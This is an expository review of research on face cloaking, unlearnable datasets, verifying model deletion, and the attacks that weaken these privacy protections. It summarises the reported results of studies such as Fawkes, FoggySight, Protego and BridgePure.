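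Checking compliance is difficult. In the Everalbum case, the FTC could demand records, interview staff and have its own people pose as customers, but the order did not require a technical examination of the company's models or storage. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported in a sworn statement that it had deleted everything the order covered. The statement has some weight because lying would be a crime, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed it. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, nevertheless treats it as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

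Clarifai, a face recognition company, received about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014 without the users' knowledge. About twelve years later, in April 2026, it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It is not publicly known how many copies or derivatives of the models had left the company by then.

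Technical audits would help only partly. *Machine Unlearning* (2023) explains that the model's owner, the party under suspicion, has both the original data and the original model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that inspecting the weights can't show whether the data was deleted, because training can produce the same weights with or without it. It proposes that the company prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure, and prove every later update too, so that it can't quietly add the data back. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) instead validates its audit against a model retrained without the deleted records. This works when the auditor knows exactly what went into fine-tuning, but not when the original training corpus is unknown.

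Both methods examine the model the company presents. Neither can rule out another copy on a disk the auditor never sees, since copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

### Who has the copy?

If anyone can download a copy of a model, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5, no one can claim that the model's abilities are out of reach. A customer's private copy doesn't make those abilities public unless someone leaks it, but the developer still can't claim to have updated or recalled every copy. Before the Miqu leak, for example, the public had no access to Mistral's model, but Mistral no longer controlled all the copies.

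An insider's copy of the old model, such as a forgotten backup or a file an employee took home, makes a company's claim of deletion false. The company may be right that its public service no longer reveals a person's data, but if the old weights are still on one of its servers, it has not deleted everything it learned from that person.

Some of these copies are also easier to count than others. Hosting sites publish lists of models and download figures, which give a lower bound on public copies but leave out torrents and private disks. A developer may know how many customers it gave weights to, but it rarely has to tell anyone, and it can't see what those customers did with them. There is no count of insider copies. Two well-known leaks aren't enough to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many closed models people have stolen without posting them.

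## Does hiding a face from recognition survive one unprotected photo?

Unprotected copies are common, but the damage they do depends on the defense. Face cloaking is the clearest case of a defense whose published success rate is based on full coverage. Fawkes, the cloaking program from Shan and colleagues, had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. They reported over 95% protection against recognition, but that figure is for people whose online photos are all cloaked. If a recognition system identifies people by finding the closest match, one uncloaked photo labeled with the person's name can undo most of the protection.

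### How a cloak works

A face recognition system uses a feature extractor to turn a new photo, called the query, into numbers called features. It then compares these features with those of a gallery of named photos.

Fawkes first chooses a target, a person whose features are very different from the user's. It draws candidates at random from a public dataset and averages the features of each candidate's photos. If Φ(x) stands for the features of the user's photo x, and C_k for the average of candidate k, the program picks the candidate with the largest value of

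min over x of Dist(Φ(x), C_k)

This is the distance between the candidate and whichever of the user's photos is closest.

For each photo x, the program then takes a photo x_T of the target and searches for the change δ that minimizes

Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), with |δ| < ρ

Here |δ| measures how different the two versions look. Shan and colleagues set its limit, ρ, at 0.007, where the change was barely visible on a full-size picture.

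In the last step, the user has to post only cloaked photos and remove her name from pictures that friends have tagged. The adversary, here called the tracker, then trains a model that ties her name to the wrong features. The model misidentifies an ordinary photo of her only if someone else's features are closer to that photo than her cloaked features are, so it has to cover enough other people for cloaking to work. In one test, protection was 68% when the model covered two people and over 99% when it covered more than six.

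Protection was complete when the user and the tracker used the same extractor. When they used different ones, it was at least 95%, provided the user made her cloaks with an extractor trained to ignore small changes. The researchers also uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one team member to face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. None of the three services recognized that person in 32 uncloaked photos.

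These results rest on four assumptions, all of which Shan and colleagues state:

- The user cloaks every photo that the tracker can link to her name.
- The tracker wants to recognize many people and makes no special effort to find her.
- The tracker cannot tell cloaked photos from ordinary ones, so it trains on both.
- The user's extractor is similar enough to the tracker's for the cloak to carry over.

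### A few ordinary photos among many

Shan and colleagues doubted that users could cloak every photo, so they trained a model on a mix of cloaked and uncloaked photos of the same person. Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the photos were uncloaked. Conditions were otherwise favorable to the user, who had the tracker's own extractor.

*FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) found the same weakness with a different way of altering photos. It measured how often at least one of a person's photos appeared among the 100 closest matches to a query. This happened about 10% of the time when the person could alter all her gallery photos, and far more often when she could alter only 75%.

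As a remedy, Shan and colleagues propose that the user open a second account under another name. She fills it with pictures of somebody else, or of an invented face, altered so that their features resemble those of her ordinary photos. The tracker's model then has two names for similar features and often gives the wrong one. With this account, protection stayed above 87% as long as ordinary photos made up less than 31% of what the tracker had. Protection averaged above 65% when the user knew only that the tracker's extractor was one of four. The remedy also works only if the tracker does not notice that the two accounts belong to the same person.

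Hoan Ton-That, the head of Clearview AI, raised an early version of the objection about old photos, saying that Fawkes came too late because his company had already scraped billions of pictures. In August 2020, Fawkes team member Ben Zhao replied that a user's cloaked photos would outnumber the older ones over time, according to the UChicago CS news site. Shan also said that Fawkes works when cloaked photos are in the majority.

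Their own test suggests that, without a second account, cloaking a majority of the photos is not enough. When 15% of the photos are ordinary, cloaked ones outnumber them by almost six to one, yet protection is down to about 39%. A person with 100 old photos online would have to post about 570 cloaked ones to get even that much protection.

### Why a single photo can be enough

The share of ordinary photos matters in this test because the tracker trains a classifier, which has to fit all the photos under one name, so many cloaked photos can outweigh a few ordinary ones. But many systems skip this training and return the name on the closest gallery photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues consider this closer to how large systems work. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their cloaks against this kind of matching, although the stronger cloaks defeated Amazon's service, which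 matches by similarity.

Suppose a street photo of the woman from the opening example is at a distance of 0.4 from her friend's birthday picture, 0.7 from the nearest stranger, and 1.2 from each of her 99 cloaked photos. The system picks the birthday picture and returns her name. The cloaked photos don't affect the result, and adding more wouldn't either, because only a picture filed under another name can turn a correct match into a wrong one. This is why the second account might still help.

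Radiya-Dixit and colleagues added one uncloaked photo to a gallery in which all the user's other photos were cloaked, and protection fell sharply. They conclude that one uncloaked upload "already breaks current attacks".

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* how much one ordinary photo can reveal. They put a single photo of a celebrity in a gallery with photos of many other people and queried it with the celebrity's other photos, all unaltered. The system recognized between 86% and 99% of the query photos on average across five celebrities, depending on the extractor. Photos of celebrities tend to be sharp and well lit, so a dark party picture would probably be less useful to a tracker.

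### The static and dynamic games

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also argue that cloaks would fail in the long run even with full coverage. They describe earlier tests as a static game in which the user alters her photos once and the tracker trains a model on them. She wins if the alterations are small and the model misidentifies an unaltered photo of her.

In the paper's dynamic game, the user posts new photos in every round, and the tracker keeps all the old ones. Both can change their methods between rounds, but the user cannot change a photo that the tracker already has. Once the tracker has a model that resists the cloaks used in a certain period, it can train on photos from that period and ignore everything posted later. This works because faces change slowly. The paper cites evidence that a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognize that person at 30.

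They tested the argument on photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they cloaked all of a different celebrity's gallery photos, so coverage was 100%. They used two versions of Fawkes, as well as LowKey, a similar program released in January 2021. A standard model misidentified the cloaked celebrities 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

A tracker can overcome these cloaks by using the public tools to cloak other people's photos, then training its extractor to give similar features to the original and cloaked versions. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the error rate after this training was 5% to 8% for protected and unprotected people alike. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might resist this by using a secret random element for each user, but nobody had yet designed one.

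The tracker can also train a detector for cloaked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built one that found 99.8% of the cloaked photos of people it had not seen in training, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. This undermines Zhao's other argument against Clearview, that its model "will not know which photos are cloaked". A tracker with a detector can discard almost every cloaked photo and train on the ordinary ones. The number of cloaked photos the user has posted then makes little difference, even if the tracker uses a classifier.

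A tracker can defeat cloaks without knowing about them, by waiting for better models. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the extractor it was built to fool. The April 2021 version caused 100% error on its new target, the Celeb1M extractor, but failed against MagFace, a model released a month earlier. It also failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had tuned for faces. LowKey worked against MagFace, but the tuned CLIP misidentified LowKey users only 16% of the time.

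CLIP was slightly less accurate than the best models on ordinary photos, but a tracker can avoid that loss by running a more accurate model first and using CLIP, which is more robust, only when the first model is unsure.

The experiments may have made the tracker's task easier than it would be in practice, because the photos came from curated collections and only one person at a time used a cloak. But only the top match counted as a success, and police looking for a suspect might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

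### Missing coverage or better models?

Incomplete cloaking explains the 39% result and the harm from a single ordinary photo, since the tracker needed no new technology in those cases. It does not explain the failures against adapted and newer models, because the celebrities had cloaked every photo.

In one experiment that involves both causes, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a person's photos with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, and tested them on the Celeb1M extractor. The new version alone had caused 100% error, but the mixture caused 6%. The old cloaks were already ineffective against this extractor, so those photos were as useful for recognizing the person as uncloaked ones. A person's effective coverage can therefore fall without anyone posting a new picture. Early Fawkes users could not regain protection by installing the update, because their old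 photos were still online or already in a tracker's gallery.

Better cloaks might help against a particular new model, at least for photos the user has yet to post, but they cannot help with photos she never cloaked.

### Photos older than the tools

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that even a perfect cloak, one that fooled every future model, would come too late for most people. A tracker can build its gallery entirely from photos posted before the first cloaking tools came out and match new pictures against those. They conclude that users should look to legislation instead.

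This argument is hard to answer because the tracker needs only a rough idea of when each photo was posted, not a detector or a better model. It applies less well to people who had no named photos online in 2020, such as today's young children, and old photos become less useful as faces age. People with no earlier photos could in principle still protect every photo, but they would then face the problem of better models.

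The researchers also worry that cloaking tools give people a false sense of security, leading some to post photos they would otherwise have kept offline. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* still recommends Fawkes, one such tool, several years after its release.

FoggySight is meant to help people whose unprotected photos a tracker already has. Volunteers alter their own photos so that the features resemble those of the person they want to protect, then post these decoys under their own names. A search for the protected person then returns many of the decoys, and her real photos appear further down the list or not at all.

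Evtimov and colleagues tested this on 19 people with 50 ordinary photos each. The protected person was still the top match 80% to 90% of the time when all the volunteers' decoys imitated the same photo of her, but only about 20% of the time when each decoy imitated a randomly chosen one.

The number of decoys needed depends on what the volunteers know. If they have the tracker's model, two to four decoys for each ordinary photo may be enough. Without it, they need at least five per photo to keep the protected person from being the top match more than half the time. Getting that rate below 10% on Microsoft's commercial service took 36 decoys per photo and much larger alterations. At that ratio, a person with 50 ordinary photos online would need 1,800 decoys.

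A volunteer who supplies too many of one person's decoys also risks being mistaken for her. Evtimov and colleagues recommend the scheme for creating doubt about who is in a picture, but call it "absolutely not sufficient for users wishing to prevent discovery". A tracker that keeps only photos from before 2020 would exclude all the decoys.

### Mixed and growing galleries

Most tests of cloaks use a gallery that never changes, but real operators sometimes add the photos they have just identified. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey by four members of the Fawkes team, gives the example of the US border agency, which keeps entry photos of foreign travelers for later comparisons. The survey also says that current tools will probably fail against a tracker determined to identify one particular person.

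Fan and colleagues simulated a determined tracker of this kind. It started with one cloaked photo of a celebrity and searched a set of ordinary photos. Whenever it recognized the celebrity, it added that photo to the gallery and searched again. Against Fawkes, the share of photos recognized rose from about 39% with a fixed gallery to 99% with a growing one, and against LowKey it rose from 9% to 99%. The comparison used only one celebrity.

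The tracker in this experiment started with no ordinary photo of the celebrity. It got one as soon as a single cloak failed, because the recognized photo was unaltered and was now matched to the celebrity's name. If each query independently has a 9% chance of success, ten queries give the tracker about a 61% chance of at least one success. A protection rate measured on single queries can therefore greatly overstate a person's protection over time.

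Fan and colleagues also developed a protection against a tracker that has one photo of a person and wants to find her other posts. It alters each post differently, so that recognizing one helps less with recognizing the next. Using the growing gallery, the tracker still found about 30% of the posts in three datasets and 50% in a fourth, compared with more than 80% in nearly all tests of earlier methods. However, this result also assumes full coverage, with the person altering every picture the tracker searches.

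Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) do vary coverage in *Protego*. Without protection, searches found 72% of a person's gallery photos. They then cloaked the queries and raised the cloaked share of the gallery from 0% to 100%. With older methods, searches found more of the person's photos as coverage rose, because those methods make a person's cloaked photos resemble each other. Protego makes them differ from each other, and searches found only 18% even when the whole gallery was cloaked.

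Every query in this coverage curve is cloaked, so the curve cannot be used to answer the question about the birthday photo. A street camera takes uncloaked pictures, and Protego does not stop them from matching an uncloaked photo in the gallery. *Protego* does report that about 1% of photos are found with uncloaked queries, but only when every gallery photo of the person is cloaked.

A test for the birthday photo would run ordinary queries against a partly cloaked gallery and count a single correct match as a failure. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) uses a suitably strict measure, counting a photo as protected only if no picture of the same person appears among the closest matches. It reports results for the top match and the top five.

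## Does an unlearnable dataset stay unlearnable when clean data is mixed in?

One uncloaked photo can defeat a face cloak such as Fawkes because a recognition system can match new pictures directly to that photo. A few clean images do much less harm to an unlearnable dataset because a network trained from scratch needs many images. But if a fifth of the images are clean, the dataset loses most of its protection. On a standard dataset, networks trained on such a mixture classify roughly 80% to 90% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with about 20% or less for most methods when every image is protected.

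### A shortcut in place of the content

Huang and colleagues find their error-minimizing noise by solving two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the noise, and f a network with weights θ. L is the network's error on the image, E the average over all images, and ε the limit on the noise. The inner problem is to find the noise that minimizes the error on each image, and the outer problem is to find the weights that minimize the same error.

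The program alternates between training the network for a few steps and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the error, cutting the noise back wherever it exceeds the limit. It stops when the network classifies nearly all the treated images correctly. The protector then publishes those images, and the adversary trains a new network on them.

The noise can differ from image to image, or all images in a class can share one pattern. If every bird picture has the same faint pattern, a network can label the training pictures correctly by detecting the pattern, without learning anything about wings or beaks. Ordinary bird pictures lack the pattern, so the network fails on them. Even random noise works if each class has its own pattern, but an adversary can get around it by stopping training early, while error-minimizing noise stayed effective throughout training.

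Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested the shortcut explanation directly by adding perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. A network trained on data treated with their own method predicted the perturbation's label 96% of the time, regardless of what the image showed. For robust error-minimizing noise, another method, the figure was 18%, so a simple link between perturbation and label does not explain every method equally well.

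Their method, PIL, builds the shortcut on purpose. It designs the perturbations with a linear classifier, which only weights and adds up pixel values. PIL takes about 40 seconds to perturb a dataset of 50,000 small images, compared with 15 hours for robust error-minimizing noise.

### The coverage cliff

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, measured how well several methods work as coverage falls. They trained ResNet-18, a common image recognition network, on mixtures of treated and clean images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. When trained only on clean data, the network classified 94.1% of test images correctly. The table gives its accuracy in percent at four levels of coverage.

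| Method | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 91.9 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 19.2 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 93.5 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 21.8 |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning | 91.9 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 8.2 |
| Autoregressive noise | 93.2 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 11.8 |

Adding error-minimizing noise to the first 80% of the images lowers the adversary's accuracy by about 3 points, and adding it to the last 20% lowers it by another 72. The other methods work quite differently, but most of their effect also comes from treating the last 20%. Targeted adversarial poisoning alters each image until a trained network mistakes it for another class, while autoregressive noise comes from a formula and needs no network.

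These conditions favored the protector because Yu and Sakuma let the perturbations shift pixel values by up to 25 steps out of 255, about three times the usual limit of 8. Huang and colleagues had already found the sharp drop at the usual limit in 2021, when accuracy fell from 87% at 80% coverage to 20% at full coverage. Liu and colleagues, who also used the usual limit for most methods, got between 80% and 86% accuracy with eight methods at 80% coverage.

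Accuracy falls most steeply even later, above 90% coverage. At 90%, the eight methods still left the adversary with an accuracy of 70% to 82%. Liu and colleagues measured nothing between 90% and 100%, so it is unclear how much protection 99% coverage would give, with 500 images left clean, or about 50 per class.

### Why the clean images still work

Liu and colleagues explain the cliff with a short theorem about gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise a model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let α be the share of treated images, L_u the average error on them, and L_c the average error on the clean training images. Training reduces the weighted sum α L_u + (1 − α) L_c. For a small step size η, one step changes the clean error by approximately

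ΔL_c = −η [ α ∇L_c · ∇L_u + (1 − α) ‖∇L_c‖² ]

The theorem assumes that the two gradients are orthogonal, or at right angles, at every point in training. Their product ∇L_c · ∇L_u is then zero, which leaves

ΔL_c = −η (1 − α) ‖∇L_c‖²

At 80% coverage, the error on clean images therefore falls at a fifth of the usual speed. An adversary that trains for long enough can still learn whatever can be learned from the clean images, and its final accuracy depends mainly on the number of clean images. This learning stops only at full coverage, where 1 − α is zero.

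If this is right, the number of clean images matters more than their share. Treating 90% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 5,000 clean ones, while treating 99% of a collection of five million leaves 50,000. A protector with a larger dataset would need to treat a larger share of it to get the same effect.

The evidence for the assumption is weaker than the theorem requires. Liu and colleagues trained networks on fully treated data and compared the gradients from clean images with those from their treated versions. They used the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. Before training, the cosine was between 0.62 and 0.73. For three of the eight methods it averaged 1.000 during the first epoch, or pass through the data, so the treated images were then moving the network's weights in almost exactly the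 same direction as clean ones would. By the tenth epoch it was within 0.1 of zero for all eight.

The assumption thus fails early in training and roughly holds later. The networks in this check also never trained on clean images, whereas the theorem is about mixtures, on which the weights would change differently during training. The theorem also describes the error on clean training images, and a network can fit those well but still do poorly on new ones.

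### How much the treated images add

The theorem implies that treated images neither help nor hinder the adversary. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained a network on a clean 40% of CIFAR-10, repeating images to keep the training set at its original size. The network reached 88.56% accuracy, and replacing the repeats with treated images made almost no difference. In another test, adding 45,000 treated images to the training data helped less than adding 5,000 clean ones. In all the mixtures they tried, the treated images never helped more than 10,000 clean images would have.

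These results support the marginal-contribution reply, which holds that protection succeeds if the treated images add almost nothing to what a model learns from the clean ones. Liu and colleagues adopt this standard, although they also describe the protector's ultimate goal as making any model trained on the data generalize poorly. In a mixture, a method can meet the standard without achieving that goal, because the model can still learn from the clean images.

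The reply may satisfy a photographer who only objects to a company profiting from her pictures, but not a dataset owner who wants to stop anyone from building a working classifier.

Protecting all of one person's photos can make that person harder to recognize, even when most of the dataset is clean. Huang and colleagues protected all the photos of 50 people in a face dataset and left those of 10,525 others clean. The trained network recognized the 50 people in clean photos only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Overall coverage was below 0.5%, but the clean training photos were all of other people, so the network couldn't use them to learn to link these 50 faces to their names.

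The same network was still good at verification, deciding whether two photos show the same person. It had learned how to compare faces from the 10,525 untreated people and could apply this to the 50 treated ones. Verification failed only when the researchers treated the photos of every person in the dataset. The score then fell to 0.53, from 0.9975 with clean data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So even a person who treats all her photos is protected only against a system that has to learn her face in training.

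### Adversaries who start from a pretrained model

Most of these experiments train a network from random weights, but developers often start from a pretrained model that has already learned about shapes and textures from other images. *When Priors Backfire* repeats the coverage tests with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos.

The next table gives both kinds of result on CIFAR-10. The results for random weights come from Liu and colleagues. The main figure in each cell is the percentage accuracy after training on the whole mixture, and the figure in parentheses is the accuracy after training on its clean part alone. The two groups used different training settings, so the useful comparison is within each cell. When trained on fully clean data, the networks reached about 92% from random weights and 84% from the pretrained model.

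| Starting point | Method | 50% coverage | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Error-minimizing noise | 89.5 (88.6) | 82.2 (79.2) | 70.4 (69.4) | 24.8 |
| Random weights | Targeted adversarial poisoning | 89.8 (88.1) | 83.9 (80.5) | 80.4 (71.1) | 19.1 |
| Random weights | PIL | 89.7 (87.7) | 83.1 (80.0) | 74.8 (68.8) | 12.8 |
| Pretrained | Error-minimizing noise | 83.0 (80.0) | 80.5 (73.9) | 77.3 (67.6) | 61.8 |
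| Pretrained | Transferable unlearnable examples | 83.5 (80.0) | 83.0 (73.9) | 83.0 (67.6) | 82.7 |
| Pretrained | BAIT | 81.1 (80.0) | 75.0 (73.9) | 71.9 (67.6) | 14.4 |

When training starts from random weights, adding the treated images usually raises accuracy by a few points. Some of this gain is noise, since clean-only accuracy at the same coverage varied by several points between runs. The largest gain in these rows is 9 points, for targeted adversarial poisoning at 90% coverage. An adversary could get about the same gain from 5,000 more clean images, so each treated image helped roughly a ninth as much as a clean one.

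With a pretrained model, the treated images can help the adversary far more. At 90% coverage, the adversary had 5,000 clean images and 45,000 treated with transferable unlearnable examples. Adding the treated images raised accuracy by 15 points, to the level reached with 40,000 clean images alone, so they helped about as much as 35,000 more clean images would have. Protection doesn't drop sharply below full coverage because this method provides almost none even at full coverage. Error-minimizing noise protects better, but the adversary still reaches 62% accuracy at full coverage.

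This is probably because a pretrained network can already use the content of the pictures, so it relies less on the shortcut. As the researchers replaced more of its layers with random ones, its accuracy after training on treated data fell steadily.

*When Priors Backfire* proposes BAIT, a method that tries to make the perturbation override the image's content. It takes an image from one class, adds the perturbation designed for another, and adjusts that perturbation until the network predicts the second class. This restores the protection at full coverage, but accuracy again rises sharply when some images are left clean, from 14% at full coverage to 72% at 90%. At 90% coverage, BAIT's treated images add about 4 points of accuracy, so the reply that treated images contribute little is much stronger for BAIT than for the older methods.

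*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) spreads the perturbation over both the coarse shapes and the fine detail of an image, because blurring removes most older perturbations. When every training image was perturbed, a ResNet-18 trained from random weights got only 9.4% of CIFAR-10 test images right, about the same as guessing. CLIP, which was pretrained on pairs of images and texts, classified 79.2% of the test images correctly without further training. Fine-tuning a small part of it raised this to 90.5% with clean images, 90.2% with images containing error-minimizing noise, and 86.2% with FUSE images.

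In that test, every training image was treated, and the adversary still got most of the benefit of clean data, even against the strongest method. The claim that treated images contribute almost nothing therefore holds fairly well for networks trained from scratch, but it is false for several well-known methods when the model is pretrained.

### Attempts to make partial coverage work

Some researchers want treated images to make the model worse when added to clean data. Yu and Sakuma argue that the usual way of designing perturbations cannot achieve this, because the adversary's training on the mixture reduces the error on clean images while the protector tries to raise the error on images of the same kind.

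Their alternative, the Parameter Matching Attack, gives the protector a more specific target. The protector first trains a deliberately bad model on clean images combined with wrongly labeled ones. It then searches for perturbations that, with the correct labels restored, lead training toward nearly the same weights as the bad model's:

min over δ of d(θ(clean ∪ treated), θ_bad)

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The protector doesn't know which clean images the adversary has, so it uses similar ones instead.

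At 80% coverage, Parameter Matching reduced accuracy to 60.2%, compared with 86% or more for the other methods in the same test. Even at 40% coverage, it reduced accuracy to 72.0%. But these results depend on letting each pixel change by up to 25 steps out of 255, almost a tenth of its range. With a limit of 16 steps, accuracy at 80% coverage was 78.0%, and with the usual limit of 8 it was 90.9%. Most researchers consider changes of up to 8 steps invisible, and at that size Parameter Matching has the same weakness as the older methods.

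It is also unclear how much harm the treated images did. The paper compares the 60.2% with training on the full clean dataset, but training on the clean fifth alone would be a fairer baseline. Huang and colleagues got 84% from a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, which suggests a loss of about 24 points. But the substitute images also came out of the dataset, and Yu and Sakuma used as many of them as treated ones. If they divided all 50,000 images this way, the adversary had only about 5,600 clean images. Liu and colleagues got 69% to 78% from 5,000, so the loss could be closer to 10 points. The treated images probably did some harm, since accuracy was 57.8% in an easier version where the protector knows the adversary's clean images and needs no substitutes.

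Zhang and colleagues report harm at the usual limit of 8 steps. Their method raises the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier:

E[ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ]

The term p(c | x) is the probability that an image x belongs to class c. If an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, even a perfect classifier will be wrong half the time. The researchers estimate these probabilities from the labels of images with similar features, then alter each image so that the classes overlap more. On CIFAR-10, this raised the estimated Bayes error from 0.06 to 0.25.

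They do give the right baseline, a network trained on just the clean half of CIFAR-10, which reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimizing noise raised accuracy to 92.51%, while adding it with their own treatment lowered it to 69.68%. Full coverage lowered it to 28.12%. But the half-and-half mixture seems to be one of their better results. Averaged over the mixtures they tried, the drop in accuracy was only about 8% larger than with error-minimizing noise.

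A loss of 21 points does not necessarily contradict the theorem of Liu and colleagues, which implies that treated images do not interfere with learning from clean ones. The theorem depends on the gradients from clean and treated images being orthogonal, and they did not check this for the Bayes-error method. That method's images keep their true labels but have features that resemble other classes, so learning them could well change the weights in a way that worsens performance on clean images, in which case ∇L_c · ∇L_u would be negative.

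The theorem's first equation also implies that the clean error stops falling once this opposition, measured by −∇L_c · ∇L_u, reaches (1 − α)/α times ‖∇L_c‖². That factor is 1 at 50% coverage, 0.25 at 80% and 0.11 at 90%, so weak opposition could be enough at high coverage, but at 50% it would have to be strong. There may also be no conflict, if the network fits its clean training images well and does worse only on new ones. Measuring the gradients during training on a mixture would help settle the question.

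Zhang and colleagues call the examples "provably unlearnable" in their title, but they prove only that the treatment does not lower the estimated Bayes error of the training data. The proof does not limit accuracy on clean test images. At full coverage, an adversary brought accuracy back up to 74.5% with adversarial training, which uses deliberately distorted images to make the network ignore small changes.

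Even if treated images do real harm in a mixture, an adversary that can identify them can leave them out. In the half-and-half test, this would raise accuracy from 69.68% back to 91.16%. Yu and Sakuma show one way to identify treated images when they arrive as a separate dataset. The adversary trains one model on each source and tests each model on clean images. A fully treated source produces a very poor model, and this check identified the sources treated with Parameter Matching every time. It would be less useful for a website where only some users treat their photos.

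Yu and Sakuma reply that the check takes extra computing and that the adversary ends up not using the protected images. Both points are true, but leaving those images out brings their marginal contribution back to zero, and the adversary still has a model as good as its clean data allows.

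## Can a few clean copies strip the protection from the rest?

Besides training on untreated images directly, an adversary can run a few of them through a public protection tool to get matched pairs of untreated and treated images. A program can learn from these pairs to remove the treatment from other images.

### Learning to reverse a treatment

Wang and colleagues measured how much damage this protection leakage can do. Their adversary can use the tool P without knowing how it works. It runs each clean image x through P to get a pair, (x, P(x)), and uses the pairs to train a program that approximates the inverse, so that P⁻¹(P(x)) ≈ x. The program, BridgePure, starts from a protected image and moves in small steps toward an estimate of the original.

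The researchers tested nine kinds of protection on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the protected images classified 10% to 24% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94% for networks trained on the originals. BridgePure then learned from 500 pairs made from other images and cleaned all 40,000. Accuracy rose above 93% for seven of the nine protections, and to 84% and 87% for the other two. With 4,000 pairs, it was about 93% or higher for all nine. Results were similar for face photos of 100 people. Three protections had cut accuracy from 88% to 2% or 3%, and BridgePure restored it to 82% to 88% using 500 pairs.

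The adversary could instead add the clean images to the training set. The next table compares the accuracy (%) of the two uses of the same images, averaged over the nine protections. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes, and a network trained on clean data reaches 74% on it.

| Dataset | Clean images | Added to the training set | Used to make pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 49.3 | 91.9 |
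| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 80.3 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 24.0 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 49.6 | 73.4 |

With 500 clean images and 40,000 treated ones, coverage is almost 99%. At that level, simple mixing leaves much of the protection in place, while pairs remove nearly all of it. On CIFAR-100, 500 pairs helped the adversary more than 4,000 clean training images did.

In most of these tests, the researchers computed the treatment for the protected images and the adversary's images together, which may have made the pairs more useful than those from a real tool. When they repeated the experiment without this advantage for three protections, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still at least 93% with 4,000 pairs, but one protection held it to 80% with 500 pairs. They also reported the best of several settings for each protection, so a real adversary might do somewhat worse.

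The clean images usually had to resemble the protected ones. When BridgePure learned from CIFAR-100 pairs and cleaned CIFAR-10 images, accuracy passed 90% for only two of the nine protections. With the datasets swapped, accuracy stayed below 60% for all nine.

For paintings, a much looser resemblance was enough. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that protects artists against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator on an artist's work to produce new pictures in that style. The tool makes small changes to a painting so that a model treats it as having a different style, such as abstract art instead of a realistic charcoal portrait. Mist is a similar tool. Wang and colleagues protected 20 paintings by one contemporary artist, with the artist's permission, and fine-tuned a generator on them. The generator's pictures were full of irregular patterns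 or blocks. After BridgePure had learned from five or ten pairs and cleaned the 20 paintings, the patterns were gone from the generated pictures.

Pairs made from paintings by Claude Monet gave the same result. An artist could therefore protect every picture and still be exposed, because the adversary can make the pairs from somebody else's work. The evidence is weaker than for classification, because it consists of sample pictures based on one artist's paintings, with no score or panel of judges.

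### Restoring the model

An adversary with clean images can also repair a model after training it on protected data. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise, and its accuracy was about 10%. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 to 5,000 clean images (5% to 10% of the training set), keeping the new weights close to the old ones, and accuracy rose to almost 80%.

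The clean images alone may explain most of this recovery. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, networks trained from scratch on only 5,000 clean images reached 69% to 78% accuracy. The recovery does show that the weights of a useful network can lie very close to those of a useless one. A protector who trains one network on the protected data and finds that it performs badly has therefore learned little about what an adversary could achieve by adjusting the weights slightly.

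Wang, Xue and colleagues therefore try to bound the accuracy of a whole neighborhood of networks. The protector trains a network on the protected data, which gives weights θ̂. The method shifts these weights by some amount v, adds random noise ε, and measures accuracy on clean images. It certifies a number ℓ such that, for every shift v no longer than η,

Pr over ε of [ accuracy(θ̂ + v + ε) ≤ ℓ ] ≥ q

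If q is 0.9, for example, at least 90% of the networks drawn around any permitted shift have an accuracy of ℓ or less. The researchers call ℓ the certified (q, η)-learnability. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the method estimates ℓ from a sample of networks. The researchers also designed perturbations that lower ℓ by up to 18.9% on ImageNet compared with other methods.

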